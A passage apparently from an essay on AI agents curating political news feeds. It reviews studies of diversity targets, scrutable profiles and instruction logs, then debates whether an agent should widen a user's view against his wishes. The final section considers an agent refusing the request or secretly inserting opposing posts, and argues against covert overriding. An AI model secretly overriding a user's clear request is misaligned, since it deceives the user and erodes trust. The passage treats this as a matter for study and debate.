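Lazar and colleagues suggest telling agents to aim for diversity. An explicit target, such as at least three in ten political posts from each party, is easier to check than a general request for balance. It also avoids the problem with Liu's sliders, because it specifies a mix rather than an average. Sato tested such targets in simulations for films and products, but not for politics.

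Another safeguard is to give people time to think before asking them what they want. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked 20 young adults to put together a news feed for an imaginary person. The participants prioritised values such as accuracy and diversity, and found the results more satisfying than a feed designed for engagement. But people may choose more worthy reading for someone else than they would for themselves. The researchers also selected participants whose behaviour didn't match their stated preferences, so the result may not apply to people whose behaviour does.

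Profiles that users can inspect would help them notice when an agent has misjudged them. In *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*, Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues (2024) had an LLM write a short description of each person's taste from their reviews of films or hotels. A recommender that used only these descriptions predicted ratings about as well as established methods, and editing a description changed its recommendations. The researchers simulated the edits, so the study doesn't show whether people would read or correct their profiles.

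*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes a similar control for feeds: a log of the user's instructions, with buttons to strengthen or weaken each one. If Ben had asked for fewer posts from the other party during a bad week, he could find the instruction later and remove it. The log wouldn't reveal bias in the model or hidden instructions from the supplier.

The ability to switch models would put some pressure on suppliers, and it could reduce sameness if the models differed enough. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier study by Ekstrand and colleagues, in which users of the MovieLens film site could choose among several recommendation algorithms and tried out alternatives before settling on one. That study used conventional recommenders. An agent's user has more to lose by switching, unless they can take their profile with them.

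None of these tests followed real people using a personal agent for long enough to see whether it narrowed their view.

### Should an agent widen a view against its user's wishes?

All these safeguards work best for people who want a broader view, but Ben has asked for a narrower one. His agent could do as he asks, refuse, or add some opposing posts without telling him.

The argument from autonomy is that Ben is entitled to decide how to spend his attention. He may have received threats from the other party's supporters, or he may deal with politics all day at work and want a rest from it. Many people dislike platforms for making decisions for them without telling them, and an agent that secretly overrode Ben would be doing the same. If he found out, he would have good reason to stop trusting it.

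A request isn't always a reliable guide to what someone wants, though. Lazar and colleagues distinguish people's observed choices from their considered preferences, the choices they would make with adequate information, better options and enough self-control. An instruction that Ben typed after an argument with his brother might not express a considered preference. But designers who believe in diversity could easily persuade themselves that Ben would agree with them on reflection, so it would be safer to ask him again when he has calmed down.

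Sunstein's civic argument for unchosen material and shared experiences doesn't depend on what Ben wants. Ben votes on laws that also bind his opponents, so they have an interest in his hearing their case. Filtering can also create a collective problem. Each person who filters out the other side has a calmer evening and affects others little, but if most voters do it, politicians have less reason to address anyone beyond their own supporters. Lazar and colleagues add that people may value a public sphere that supports democratic debate even if none of their individual clicks reflect this.

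It is less clear that forcing exposure on people would achieve this. Neither Nyhan's Facebook experiment nor Sharma's disagreeing chatbot did much to change political attitudes. Nguyen's point that exposure can backfire on people who distrust the source applies even more strongly to posts they have asked not to see. Someone, probably the agent's supplier, would also have to decide which views Ben must see. Still, the civic argument doesn't require people to change their minds, because citizens may treat one another more fairly if they know their opponents' reasons.

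The civic argument seems strong enough to justify showing a broad range of views by default and disclosing what the agent leaves out, but not secretly overriding a clear request. Ben's agent could hide the posts, tell him each week how many it had hidden and from whom, and occasionally ask whether he still wanted the filter. It should also keep his preference out of its answers to factual questions, so that if he asks what a tax bill would cost, he gets the same figure as someone in the other party.
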